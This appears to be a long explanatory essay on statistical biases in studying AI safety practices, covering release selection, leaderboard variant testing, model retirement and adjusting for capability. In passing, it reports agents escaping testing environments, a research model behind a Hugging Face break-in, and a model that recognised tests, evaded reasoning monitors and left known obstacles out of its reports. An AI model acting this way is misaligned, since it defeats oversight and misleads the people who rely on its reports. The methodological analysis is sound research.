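The harm per model trained is less precise than it looks because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that each release adds to the total use of AI. If customers instead divide the same amount of use among more models, the harm rate among released models matters more than the number of releases. The second is that unreleased models are harmless, but keeping a model from the public only reduces the harm it can do. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the break-in at Hugging Face as mainly the work of an internal research model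 that OpenAI did not plan to release. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments.

### Truncation by death

The harm among models that developers would release either way is a type of estimand that medical statisticians developed for studies in which some patients die before anyone can measure the outcome. They call this problem truncation by death. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) describes an example from the early 1990s, when Rubin was a consultant on a trial of a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The researchers wanted to measure quality of life after two years, but many patients had died by then and so had no quality of life to measure.

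Rubin uses a deliberately extreme invented population to show what can go wrong.

| Patients | Share | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only with the drug | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Live only without the drug | 20% | dead | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | dead | dead |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%, and it raises quality of life by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it. Yet in a large randomised trial, it would seem to reduce quality of life by 50 points. Survivors who took the drug would average 700, because a third of them score 900 and two-thirds score 600, while survivors who did not take it would average 750. The patients the drug saves are so ill that they lower the treated group's average.

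Random assignment does not solve this, because the deaths come after it. The same is true of the invented AI models, whose developers in effect assigned the practice at random. In *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026) draw nearly the same diagram for patients as the one above for models. In their example, treatment and age both affect survival, and age also affects quality of life. They conclude that comparing treated and untreated survivors does not estimate a causal effect, because the two groups contain different kinds of people.

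Frangakis and Rubin proposed a remedy in 2002, called principal stratification. It groups people by the pair of outcomes they would have, survival with the treatment and survival without it, whereas an ordinary analysis groups them by whether they actually survived. The treatment affects actual survival but cannot affect the pair. *Hard, harder, hardest* compares membership of such a group to a characteristic that each person already had when the trial began. A comparison within one group is therefore a causal effect, since it concerns the same people with and without treatment. Only those who would live either way have a quality of life in both cases, and the effect on them is the survivor average causal effect:

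$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid R(1)=R(0)=1],$$

with R now standing for survival. If R stands for release, the formula gives the effect of a safety practice on models that developers would release either way.

Calculating this effect in the invented example requires an assumption about how release decisions with the practice relate to those without it. The usual assumption is monotonicity. For patients, this means that treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it. For models, it means that any model developers would release without the practice would also be released with it. Each group of 200 models then divides as follows.

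| Models | Low hazard | High hazard | Harm with the practice | Harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released either way | 60 | 10 | 2.51% | 3.14% |
| Released only with the practice | 30 | 50 | 5.60% | not released |
| Never released | 10 | 40 | not released | not released |

Among the 70 models that developers would release anyway, the practice lowers the expected number of harmful ones from 2.20 to 1.76. But it also lets developers release another 80 models, which add an expected 4.48 harmful ones, so the total rises from 2.20 to 6.24.

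A researcher could observe only part of this table. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains that, under monotonicity, everyone who survives without the treatment would also survive with it. Similarly, the 70 models released without the practice all belong in the first row, and their harm rate of 3.14% is observable. The 150 models released with the practice are a mixture of the first two rows, and the researcher cannot tell which models belong to which row. Calculating the 2.51% figure therefore also requires knowing each model's latent hazard and assuming that, among models with the same hazard, those that would be released either way respond to the practice like the rest.

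Monotonicity can fail for AI models. Safety training can make a model refuse so many ordinary requests that nobody would buy it, and a developer might then shelve a model it would have released without that training. Suppose that, among models with the same hazard, release with the practice and release without it are independent. The observed release rates would not change, but only 60 of every 200 models would be released either way, and their harm rates would be 2.24% with the practice and 2.80% without it.

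Statisticians disagree about how useful this kind of estimand is. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that it describes an unknown part of the population that may be very small or not exist, and that estimating it relies on assumptions no real experiment could refute. In a panel at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen discussed a vaccine trial that measured the amount of HIV in people who would catch the virus with or without the vaccine. He pointed out that nobody knows who those people are, or who they will be in the next population. Devan Mehrotra, who had used the method for the main analysis of a landmark trial, defended it.

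The objection seems stronger for AI models than for patients, because the group depends on developers' release standards, which can change. As OpenAI demands more evidence, fewer of its models would be released both with and without the safety practice. An effect estimated for that group in 2025 could therefore describe a different set of models than one estimated in 2026, even if the practice worked just as before.

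A developer can still run any benchmark on a shelved model, whereas a patient who has died can no longer be assessed. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it because the results were poor. When the outcome is a test score, the values for unreleased models are missing from the public data, but a developer could supply them. Harm in public use is closer to quality of life after a patient has died, because a model that nobody has deployed has no record of such harm.

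### When release decisions distort the comparison less

This assumes that developers reject a fair number of models and can tell which are hazardous. If either assumption is false, the bias shrinks. The table below shows by how much, using different release rates in the invented example. The true ratio is 0.80 throughout.

| Release decisions | With the practice: low hazard, high hazard | Without it: low hazard, high hazard | Ratio among released models |
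|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 90%, 60% | 60%, 10% | 1.32 |
| Developers release nearly everything | 98%, 95% | 95%, 85% | 0.82 |
| Half of decisions ignore safety | 80%, 65% | 65%, 40% | 0.89 |
| Tests miss half of the hazardous models | 90%, 75% | 60%, 35% | 0.91 |

If developers release nearly everything, a study of released models is almost a study of all models. There is some reason to think their standards are often loose. Mowshowitz considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", and OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had similar results on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. But OpenAI had just abandoned a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, so its standards do exclude some models. It also tightened them after the Hugging Face incident, so selection may be stronger in data from late 2026 than in older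 data. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of models developers reject on safety grounds, and one well-publicised case is not enough to estimate it.

Commercial pressure would also reduce the bias if it made developers release models without regard to safety. In the third row of the table, developers ignore both the hazard and the practice in half of their decisions, and release 70% of the models in that half. The practice then looks helpful again, although less helpful than it really is.

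Commercial decisions may be related to hazard, though. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want a persistent agent, but persistence might also lead it to ignore limits on its actions. If developers choose models for such traits, latent hazard could make release more likely, and the bias could change direction.

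Developers also cannot select on a hazard that their tests fail to detect. In the last row of the table, developers use the original release rates but mistake half of the high-hazard models for low-hazard ones, and the ratio falls from 1.32 to 0.91. The tests would have to catch about 70% of the high-hazard models for the practice to look harmful. If they caught none, there would be no bias. But missing half of the high-hazard models also raises the expected number of harmful released models from 8.4 to 12.1. Better screening may therefore protect the public while making comparisons among released models less informative.

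Evidence suggests that current tests miss some hazards. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a strict review. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time, and takes similar scores on successive models as a sign that safety has worsened.

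Developers can improve their tests. OpenAI once paused its employees' use of a model built for long tasks after incidents that included unwanted behaviour, and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in actual use. Because such tests detect more of the latent hazard, release decisions based on them can distort later comparisons more.

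When release tests are poor at detecting real harm, selecting models on them causes little bias in studies that measure harm in actual use. But many researchers score released models on benchmarks much like the ones developers use in their reviews. Release then depends on nearly the same quantity the researcher is measuring, and the bias can be large even if that quantity has little to do with real harm.

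## Survivorship among released models and reported scores

Survivorship bias is the distortion that comes from studying only the models, versions or scores that remain visible after others have dropped out. OpenAI removed a whole model from view when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers that do release a model have usually tested many variants and publish only one. They may also leave some of that variant's scores unreported, and may withdraw the model a year or so later, so that outsiders can't test it again.

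### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence about dropped variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model with a 17-point lead over another should win about 52% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several private variants at once and published only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and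 so has a stake in how it is run.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they ran a small experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. The intervals were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of 10 or 11 points, and two copies with that much noise would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company can exploit this noise by testing many variants, and here it was enough to move a model several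 places.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. Under a policy published in March 2024, any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Equal access matters for fairness, but it would not stop the best of 27 scores from being inflated. In its first reply, LMArena said that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this does not address the main point, since companies can still choose the variant with the highest score while the other scores stay unpublished.

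### How the best of several scores becomes inflated

Suppose a developer tests k variants that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score has a standard error of σ, and the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ. If the errors are normally distributed and the developer publishes the highest score, then on average

$$E[\text{published score}]-\mu=m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

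where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one variant. For five it is 1.16, half the expected range in the table that Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, provides. For 27 it is about 2.00, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. With a standard error of 10 points, the average inflation is as follows.

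| Variants tested | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 6.3 |

Testing similar variants inflates the score less because chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If a benchmark happens to contain questions that suit one variant, the same questions will suit a near-copy, so the developer gains little by choosing between them. With a correlation of 1, testing more variants doesn't inflate the score at all.

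In practice some variants are better than others, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. If the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer of 27 will be about 28 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to luck.

The size of the inflation on the Arena is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants added about 50 points to the best score. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, an 11-point gain would imply a standard error of about 5 points, half that of the identical copies. Both estimates could be right if they apply to different amounts of data.

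LMArena adds that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. Once a score includes as many new votes as the company used to choose its variant, half of the inflation remains, and that share keeps falling as more votes arrive. LMArena therefore planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. A fixed benchmark lacks this correction because rerunning the same questions mostly repeats the same chance errors.

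### The decision to publish as a collider

König and colleagues use these findings to illustrate selection bias in studies of existing models. Publication is a collider because it depends on both the provider and the benchmark score. With luck drawn as a separate variable, the open path is *training recipe ← provider → publication ← luck → benchmark score*. A recipe can look better than it is because the providers that use it can choose among several noisy scores.

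For example, suppose one provider tests five variants of a new recipe, another tests one model made with an old recipe, and each publishes only its best score. The recipes are equally good. If the scores have independent errors with a standard error of 10 points, the new recipe will lead by 11.6 points on average in the published scores, even though there would be no average difference between the recipes across all six scores.

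Luck affects which score is published only for the provider that tested several variants, because the other provider publishes its one score regardless. This kind of interaction creates collider bias. If both providers published the best of five similarly noisy scores, both scores would be too high by the same amount, and the comparison between the recipes would be unbiased. So a researcher needs to know whether one provider tested more variants than the other, or whether its variants were more alike.

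### How much hidden testing a lead can withstand

Outsiders rarely know either of these things, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants it would take for a published lead to stop being statistically significant.

Let z be the lead over a competitor, divided by its standard error. Let ρ_w be the correlation between the scores of two variants from the same provider, and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's. If every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, the chance that the best of k variants leads by at least z is

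$$p_k(z)=E\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt r\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right],\qquad r=1-\frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}.$$

Here H is a standard normal variable representing the luck the variants share, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Once H is fixed, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so raising Φ to the power k gives the chance that all k variants fall short of z. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one reaches z, and the expectation averages that chance over H.

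The sensitivity curve shows the largest k for which p_k stays at or below 5%, for each assumed minimum value of ρ_w. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead is still significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the provider tested.

Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. In the leaderboard's first version, the top model's lead had a z of 2.61. The table shows how many hidden variants this lead could withstand. The last column also allows for error in the estimates of ρ_b and of the lead's standard error.

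| Assumed minimum correlation | Variants, basic calculation | Variants, allowing for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

If the provider had tested 27 variants, as Meta did on the Arena, the lead would be significant only if the minimum correlation were at least 0.69 in the basic calculation, or 0.85 in the stricter one. In twelve families of related public models, the highest minimum correlation was 0.79. Whether the lead counts as significant can therefore depend on a correlation that only the provider could calculate.

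Pooling questions across benchmarks can also give the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on 14,042 questions from MMLU and 1,319 from GSM8K. When they pooled all the questions, the correlation between variants was 0.90. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, and a score from fewer questions is noisier, so GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance in the combined score with only 9% of the questions. The correlation between variants was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, which made it only 0.46 for the combined score. Using 0.90 would greatly overstate how much hidden testing the lead could withstand.

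The correlation of 0.46 assumes that the 57 subjects in MMLU are fixed and the individual questions are a random sample. If the subjects could also have been different, MMLU becomes the main source of variance and the correlation rises to 0.92. The appropriate assumption depends on the research question.

For most of the leaderboard, statistically insignificant leads were a bigger problem than hidden testing. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which a model ranked directly above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was not statistically significant even before any correction for hidden variants, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. After correcting for 27 variants, their method rejected two of the remaining three leads and could not assess the third, because the two models were too similar for the method's assumptions. The Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and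 usually stricter, did support the third lead.

Neighbouring models are the hardest to tell apart, so the audit doesn't show that the whole ranking is meaningless. It also doesn't show that anyone tested variants secretly, since the figure of 27 comes from a different leaderboard. The method assumes that the provider fixed its set of variants in advance. If the provider uses each result to design the next variant, which seems likely in practice, the curve isn't guaranteed to hold.

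Hidden testing may inflate scores more on the Arena. Yang and Chen analysed a public set of 135,632 votes and found that the errors of models from the same provider were almost uncorrelated, partly because different models took part in different contests. This result is close to the case of independent errors in the table above, where each extra variant inflates the score most.

### Applying this to safety scores

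Chatbot Arena measures user preference, and the Open LLM Leaderboard measures capability. Neither study shows how often developers choose variants by their safety scores, but the same arithmetic would apply if they did.

Suppose every model has a true attack success rate of 20%, and developers measure it with 200 attacks, for a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Developers that use a certain safety practice test 27 variants each and publish the one with the lowest rate, while the others test a single model. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the published rates will average about 16.2% with the practice and 20% without it. The practice has no effect, but it seems to prevent almost a fifth of successful attacks.

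This assumes that developers choose variants by their safety scores. If they choose by capability instead, and luck on the capability test is unrelated to luck on the safety test, selection won't inflate the safety score. The published model could still be more or less safe than the average variant as a result of the choice, but that difference would be real.

The point about correlations also applies to safety averages. If an index gives equal weight to a test with 2,000 harmful requests and one with 100 jailbreaks, and single items are equally noisy in both, the jailbreaks will contribute about 95% of the variance. How much a developer gains by testing many variants then depends largely on how similarly the variants perform on those 100 jailbreaks. Yang and Chen found that the training method also matters. Ten variants made with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs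 of better and worse answers, had a median correlation of 0.81 on the combined score, compared with 0.56 for variants of the same base model trained on example answers. If the same held for safety tests, developers would gain less by choosing among models trained on preferences than among models trained on example answers.

Developers can also bias the record by leaving out bad scores, even if they test no extra variants. Many publish a model card, a document that describes the model and its test results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose results selectively. In the example above, suppose each developer has one model and publishes its attack success rate only if it is below 20%. About half will publish, and their rates will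 average 17.7%. If developers that use a safety practice publish every result while the rest publish only good ones, a useless practice will appear to raise the attack success rate by 2.3 percentage points.

Missing scores are easier to notice than missing variants, because a researcher can see that a model card omits a common benchmark. A researcher with access to the published model can run that benchmark independently. They can also test the model with new attacks, which removes the score inflation from choosing a variant that did well by chance.

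### When models disappear

AI models can drop out of an evaluation before it ends, as patients do in medical studies, where this is called loss to follow-up. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had nearly stopped entering 205 of its 243 public models in new contests, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and about 88% of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. LMArena responded that it would mark retired models clearly.

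Removing a model can distort the scores of those that stay. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models competed while the prompts gradually shifted from one type of task to another. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the researchers removed the losing model halfway through, its old defeats still counted but it could not win on the new task, and the ranking of the four models differed from the ranking without the removal. Safety tests could have the same problem if a model's score comes from old attacks and its competitors face new ones.

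Researchers can still test a model that has left a leaderboard, but often cannot test one that its developer has retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as retired on 15 June 2026, about thirteen months after their release. Requests to a retired model fail on the platforms that Anthropic operates, though some partners set their own dates. A researcher who discovered a new kind of jailbreak in December 2026 could therefore no longer use Anthropic's platforms to compare its effect on Opus 4, which had ASL-3 protections, and Sonnet 4, which did not. Of the three models whose misaligned behaviour Anthropic compared in October 2025, only Claude Haiku 4.5 was still available, because Anthropic had retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

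Model retirement already affects many published papers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Among the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% had used at least one that the company had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, all of the closed models they used from these companies had been shut down. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version, so readers may not know which version to test even when a model is still available.

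Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that a third of the medical papers using Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after the model was retired. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it studied became unavailable within about eleven weeks.

Retirement can bias a long-term safety study by changing how long models are available and which ones remain. If people find one new jailbreak a month in every model, a model available for two years will have twice as many known jailbreaks as one retired after a year. Counting jailbreaks per month solves this, as long as retirement is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. But suppose 50 models have an attack success rate of 30% and another 50 have a rate of 10%. If developers retire 40 of the more dangerous models and 20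 of the safer ones, the average rate among those still available falls from 20% to 15%, although no model has become safer.

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. This suggests that retirement depends more on a model's age than on how dangerous it is. Retirement by age wouldn't bias a comparison between models released at the same time, but it would shorten the time anyone has to discover their faults. Researchers can keep their own copies of open-weight models, however, so a study of old models will contain too many of them. People often run these models without the filters and monitoring that a company can add to its own service.

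Developers could reduce the loss by preserving models. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps later tests possible, but it doesn't give outsiders access now. To test an output filter or a monitor as users encountered it, researchers would need a copy of that safeguard as well as the weights.

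Anthropic has made one exception to removing models when it retires them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept Opus 3 available to paying users, and to others on request, after retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting, and describes it as the company's most aligned model at the time of its release in March 2024. Anthropic has retired all its other models from that year, so a researcher who judged them by Opus 3, the only one still available, would probably overestimate how well they behaved.

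## Conditioning in the analysis: equal capability and correct answers only

Even a researcher with complete data on every model ever trained can create collider bias by adjusting for a variable that the safety practice changes. The best-known case of this error comes from research on newborn babies.

### Smoking and low birth weight

Babies whose mothers smoke are lighter on average and more likely to die in their first weeks. Light babies are also more likely to die. Yet among light babies, those whose mothers smoke die less often than those whose mothers don't, as Jacob Yerushalmy discovered decades ago. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* reports that the pattern reverses above about 3,000 grams, and that similar crossovers appear when researchers compare twins with single babies, or mothers with and without high blood pressure.

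In 2006, Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues explained the paradox as collider bias. The diagram is *smoking → birth weight ← birth defect → death*, where the birth defect stands for any hidden cause of both low weight and death. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Tyler VanderWeele's explanation. If the mother of a light baby smokes, smoking is probably the reason the baby is light. If she doesn't smoke, there must be another cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause may be far more dangerous.

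In an invented example, 10,000 babies are born to smokers and 10,000 to non-smokers. In both groups, 2% of the babies have a serious defect, which always makes them light. Among babies without a defect, smoking raises the share who are light from 5% to 15%. Smoking also raises the risk of death, from 20% to 25% for babies with a defect and from 0.5% to 1% for those without. Weight itself has no effect on survival.

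| Mothers | Light babies with a defect | Other light babies | Deaths among light babies | Death rate, light babies | Death rate, all babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 200 | 490 | 42 | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Smokers | 200 | 1,470 | 65 | 3.9% | 1.5% |

Smoking harms every baby here, but among light babies it seems to prevent more than a third of deaths.

Adjusting for birth weight can also distort the overall estimate. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, analysed 10 million American births. Smokers' babies were 2.49 times as likely as non-smokers' babies to die within 28 days, but only 2.03 times as likely after stratifying by birth weight. Many researchers adjust for a variable whenever doing so changes the estimate, so they would choose the lower figure. Schisterman and colleagues argue that the drop may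 be overadjustment bias, their term for bias caused by adjusting for a mediator or a consequence of one. Smoking slows growth in the womb, which may kill the baby, and low birth weight is a sign of that slow growth. Stratifying by weight would therefore remove part of the harm being measured, and would also open the path through the birth defect.

Some epidemiologists avoid the paradox by dividing the deaths at each stage of pregnancy by all the fetuses still at risk, instead of by the babies born at that stage. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* notes that the crossover then disappears.

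### Comparing models at equal capability

Researchers often want to compare AI models "at equal capability", for example by adjusting for each model's MMLU score. Whether this repeats the birth-weight error depends partly on whether safety practices change capability.

There is evidence that safety training sometimes does. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the change in reasoning performance as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta)-J_r(\theta_0),$$

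where θ₀ is the model before safety training, θ is the model afterwards and J_r is its performance on reasoning tasks. If Δ_r is negative, its size is the "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the dataset which made it safer also cost it more general capability. Studies like this compare a model with itself before and after training, so they are good evidence that the training caused the loss.

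The size of the tax varies, though. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the loss depends on how researchers train and test the model, and that they should measure it each time, whereas the survey's definition calls the loss inevitable. Some methods reduce the tax, including one in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning before safety training starts.

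When the tax isn't zero, capability is a mediator on the path *safety training → capability → attack success rate*. It is also a collider on the path *safety training → capability ← developer's resources → attack success rate*, because a rich developer can afford both a more capable model and more people to find and fix its faults.

A simple model shows what adjusting does to each path. Let A be 1 for models with safety training and 0 for the rest. Let K be capability in benchmark points, Y the attack success rate in percentage points, and R the developer's resources, scaled so that one unit adds one point of capability. Suppose that

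$$K=K_0-5A+R+e,\qquad Y=Y_0-10A-0.8K-1.2R.$$

Here e stands for everything else that affects capability. R and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and developers use safety training without regard to either. Safety training directly lowers the attack success rate by 10 points. But it also lowers capability by 5 points, which raises the attack success rate by 4 points because disguised attacks succeed more often against less capable models.

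| Comparison of models with and without safety training | Difference in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All models | −6 points |
| Models with equal capability and equal resources | −10 points |
| Models with equal capability | −13 points |

A plain comparison of all the models finds the total effect of −6 points. Adjusting for capability removes the 4 points of harm, but it also opens the path through resources. If a model lost five points of capability to safety training and still matches a model without that training, it must have had a five-point advantage from another source. On average, half of that advantage comes from having a richer developer, whose other precautions lower the attack success rate by another 3 points. The adjusted comparison therefore makes safety training look more than twice as useful as it is.

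A benchmark measures capability with some error, which weakens the adjustment. In a linear model by Schisterman and colleagues, if noise makes up half of the measurement's variance among cases with the same treatment, adjusting removes only half of the effect that runs through the mediator, here capability. Adjusting for a poor benchmark would then estimate neither the total effect nor the direct effect.

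### Why researchers adjust for capability

Adjusting for capability is still useful because it blocks the confounding path *safety practice ← developer's resources → capability → safety score*. Rich developers may use safety practices more often, and their models may score well on a safety benchmark simply because the models are more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* that this was a serious concern for the models of the time. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and standardised each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differed most. They used this sum, which captured about 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then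 calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Another model rates its conversation highly | 0.79 |
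| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists the attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | It lacks knowledge that would help an attacker | −0.86 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. That share depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Tests of ethical knowledge tended to track capability, while tests of behavior, including the jailbreak tests, did not.

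Ren and colleagues doubted that adjusting for capability would solve the problem for long. Research on image classifiers once used safety metrics that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues preferred benchmarks designed to leave capability out. For example, the Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. It combines calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for calibration error alone. When a measure like calibration error is available, researchers have less reason to condition on capability.

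Later tests found no stable relationship between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' scores on Chatbot Arena and their safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability by MMLU and GPQA. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the set to about 40 models, the last two figures became −0.16 and 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance.

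Such correlations are unreliable in small samples. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, models judge records of what agents did. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and the share of harmless records it recognised as harmless was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for twenty.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability differed in safety depending on who made them. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and for more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. They stress that these findings are not causal. But the findings suggest that capability is a poor proxy for the other things developers do differently, so adjusting for it may leave much of the confounding in place.

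### Which adjustment answers which question

To estimate the total effect of safety training, a researcher should adjust for capability *before* the training, for example by testing the base model. In the equations above, this gives the correct −6 points, and it would still do so if developers chose which models to train based on that earlier capability. If the base model isn't public, the computing power used in pre-training is a possible substitute. Ren and colleagues could find or estimate it for 21 of their 26 chat models.

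Adjusting for the finished model's capability is right when the practice cannot have changed it. An output filter, for instance, does not alter the underlying model, so a researcher can adjust for that model's capability measured without the filter.

A researcher may also want the direct effect, which excludes any effect the practice has by making the model less capable. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a practice that only made an agent clumsier would raise its safety score. To find out whether the agent has become less willing to do harm, the researcher has to hold capability fixed, which in turn requires adjusting for the common causes of capability and safety, such as the developer's resources. Without that adjustment, the estimate in the example is −13 points instead of −10.

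Lost capability can also make a model look less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful or unsafe prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered these prompts with a single letter, and an automated judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. An adjustment for capability might have hidden this measurement fault. The researchers found it because they also measured capability and coherence and read the answers.

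A customer who only has to choose between two equally capable models can compare their safety directly, because the customer doesn't need to know why one is safer.

### Scoring only finished tasks or correct answers

Researchers can also condition on capability without adjusting for it, by leaving out the tasks a model failed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found that more capable models generally acted more safely. But its safety rate covers only the runs in which the agent carried out the task.

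Suppose an agent attempts 50 simple tasks and 50 complex ones, and acts safely on 90% of the simple tasks and 50% of the complex ones. If it finishes them all, its safety rate is 70%. Now suppose a safety practice has no effect on how safely the agent acts but makes it fail on 30 of the complex tasks. Among the 70 tasks it still finishes, its safety rate is 79%.

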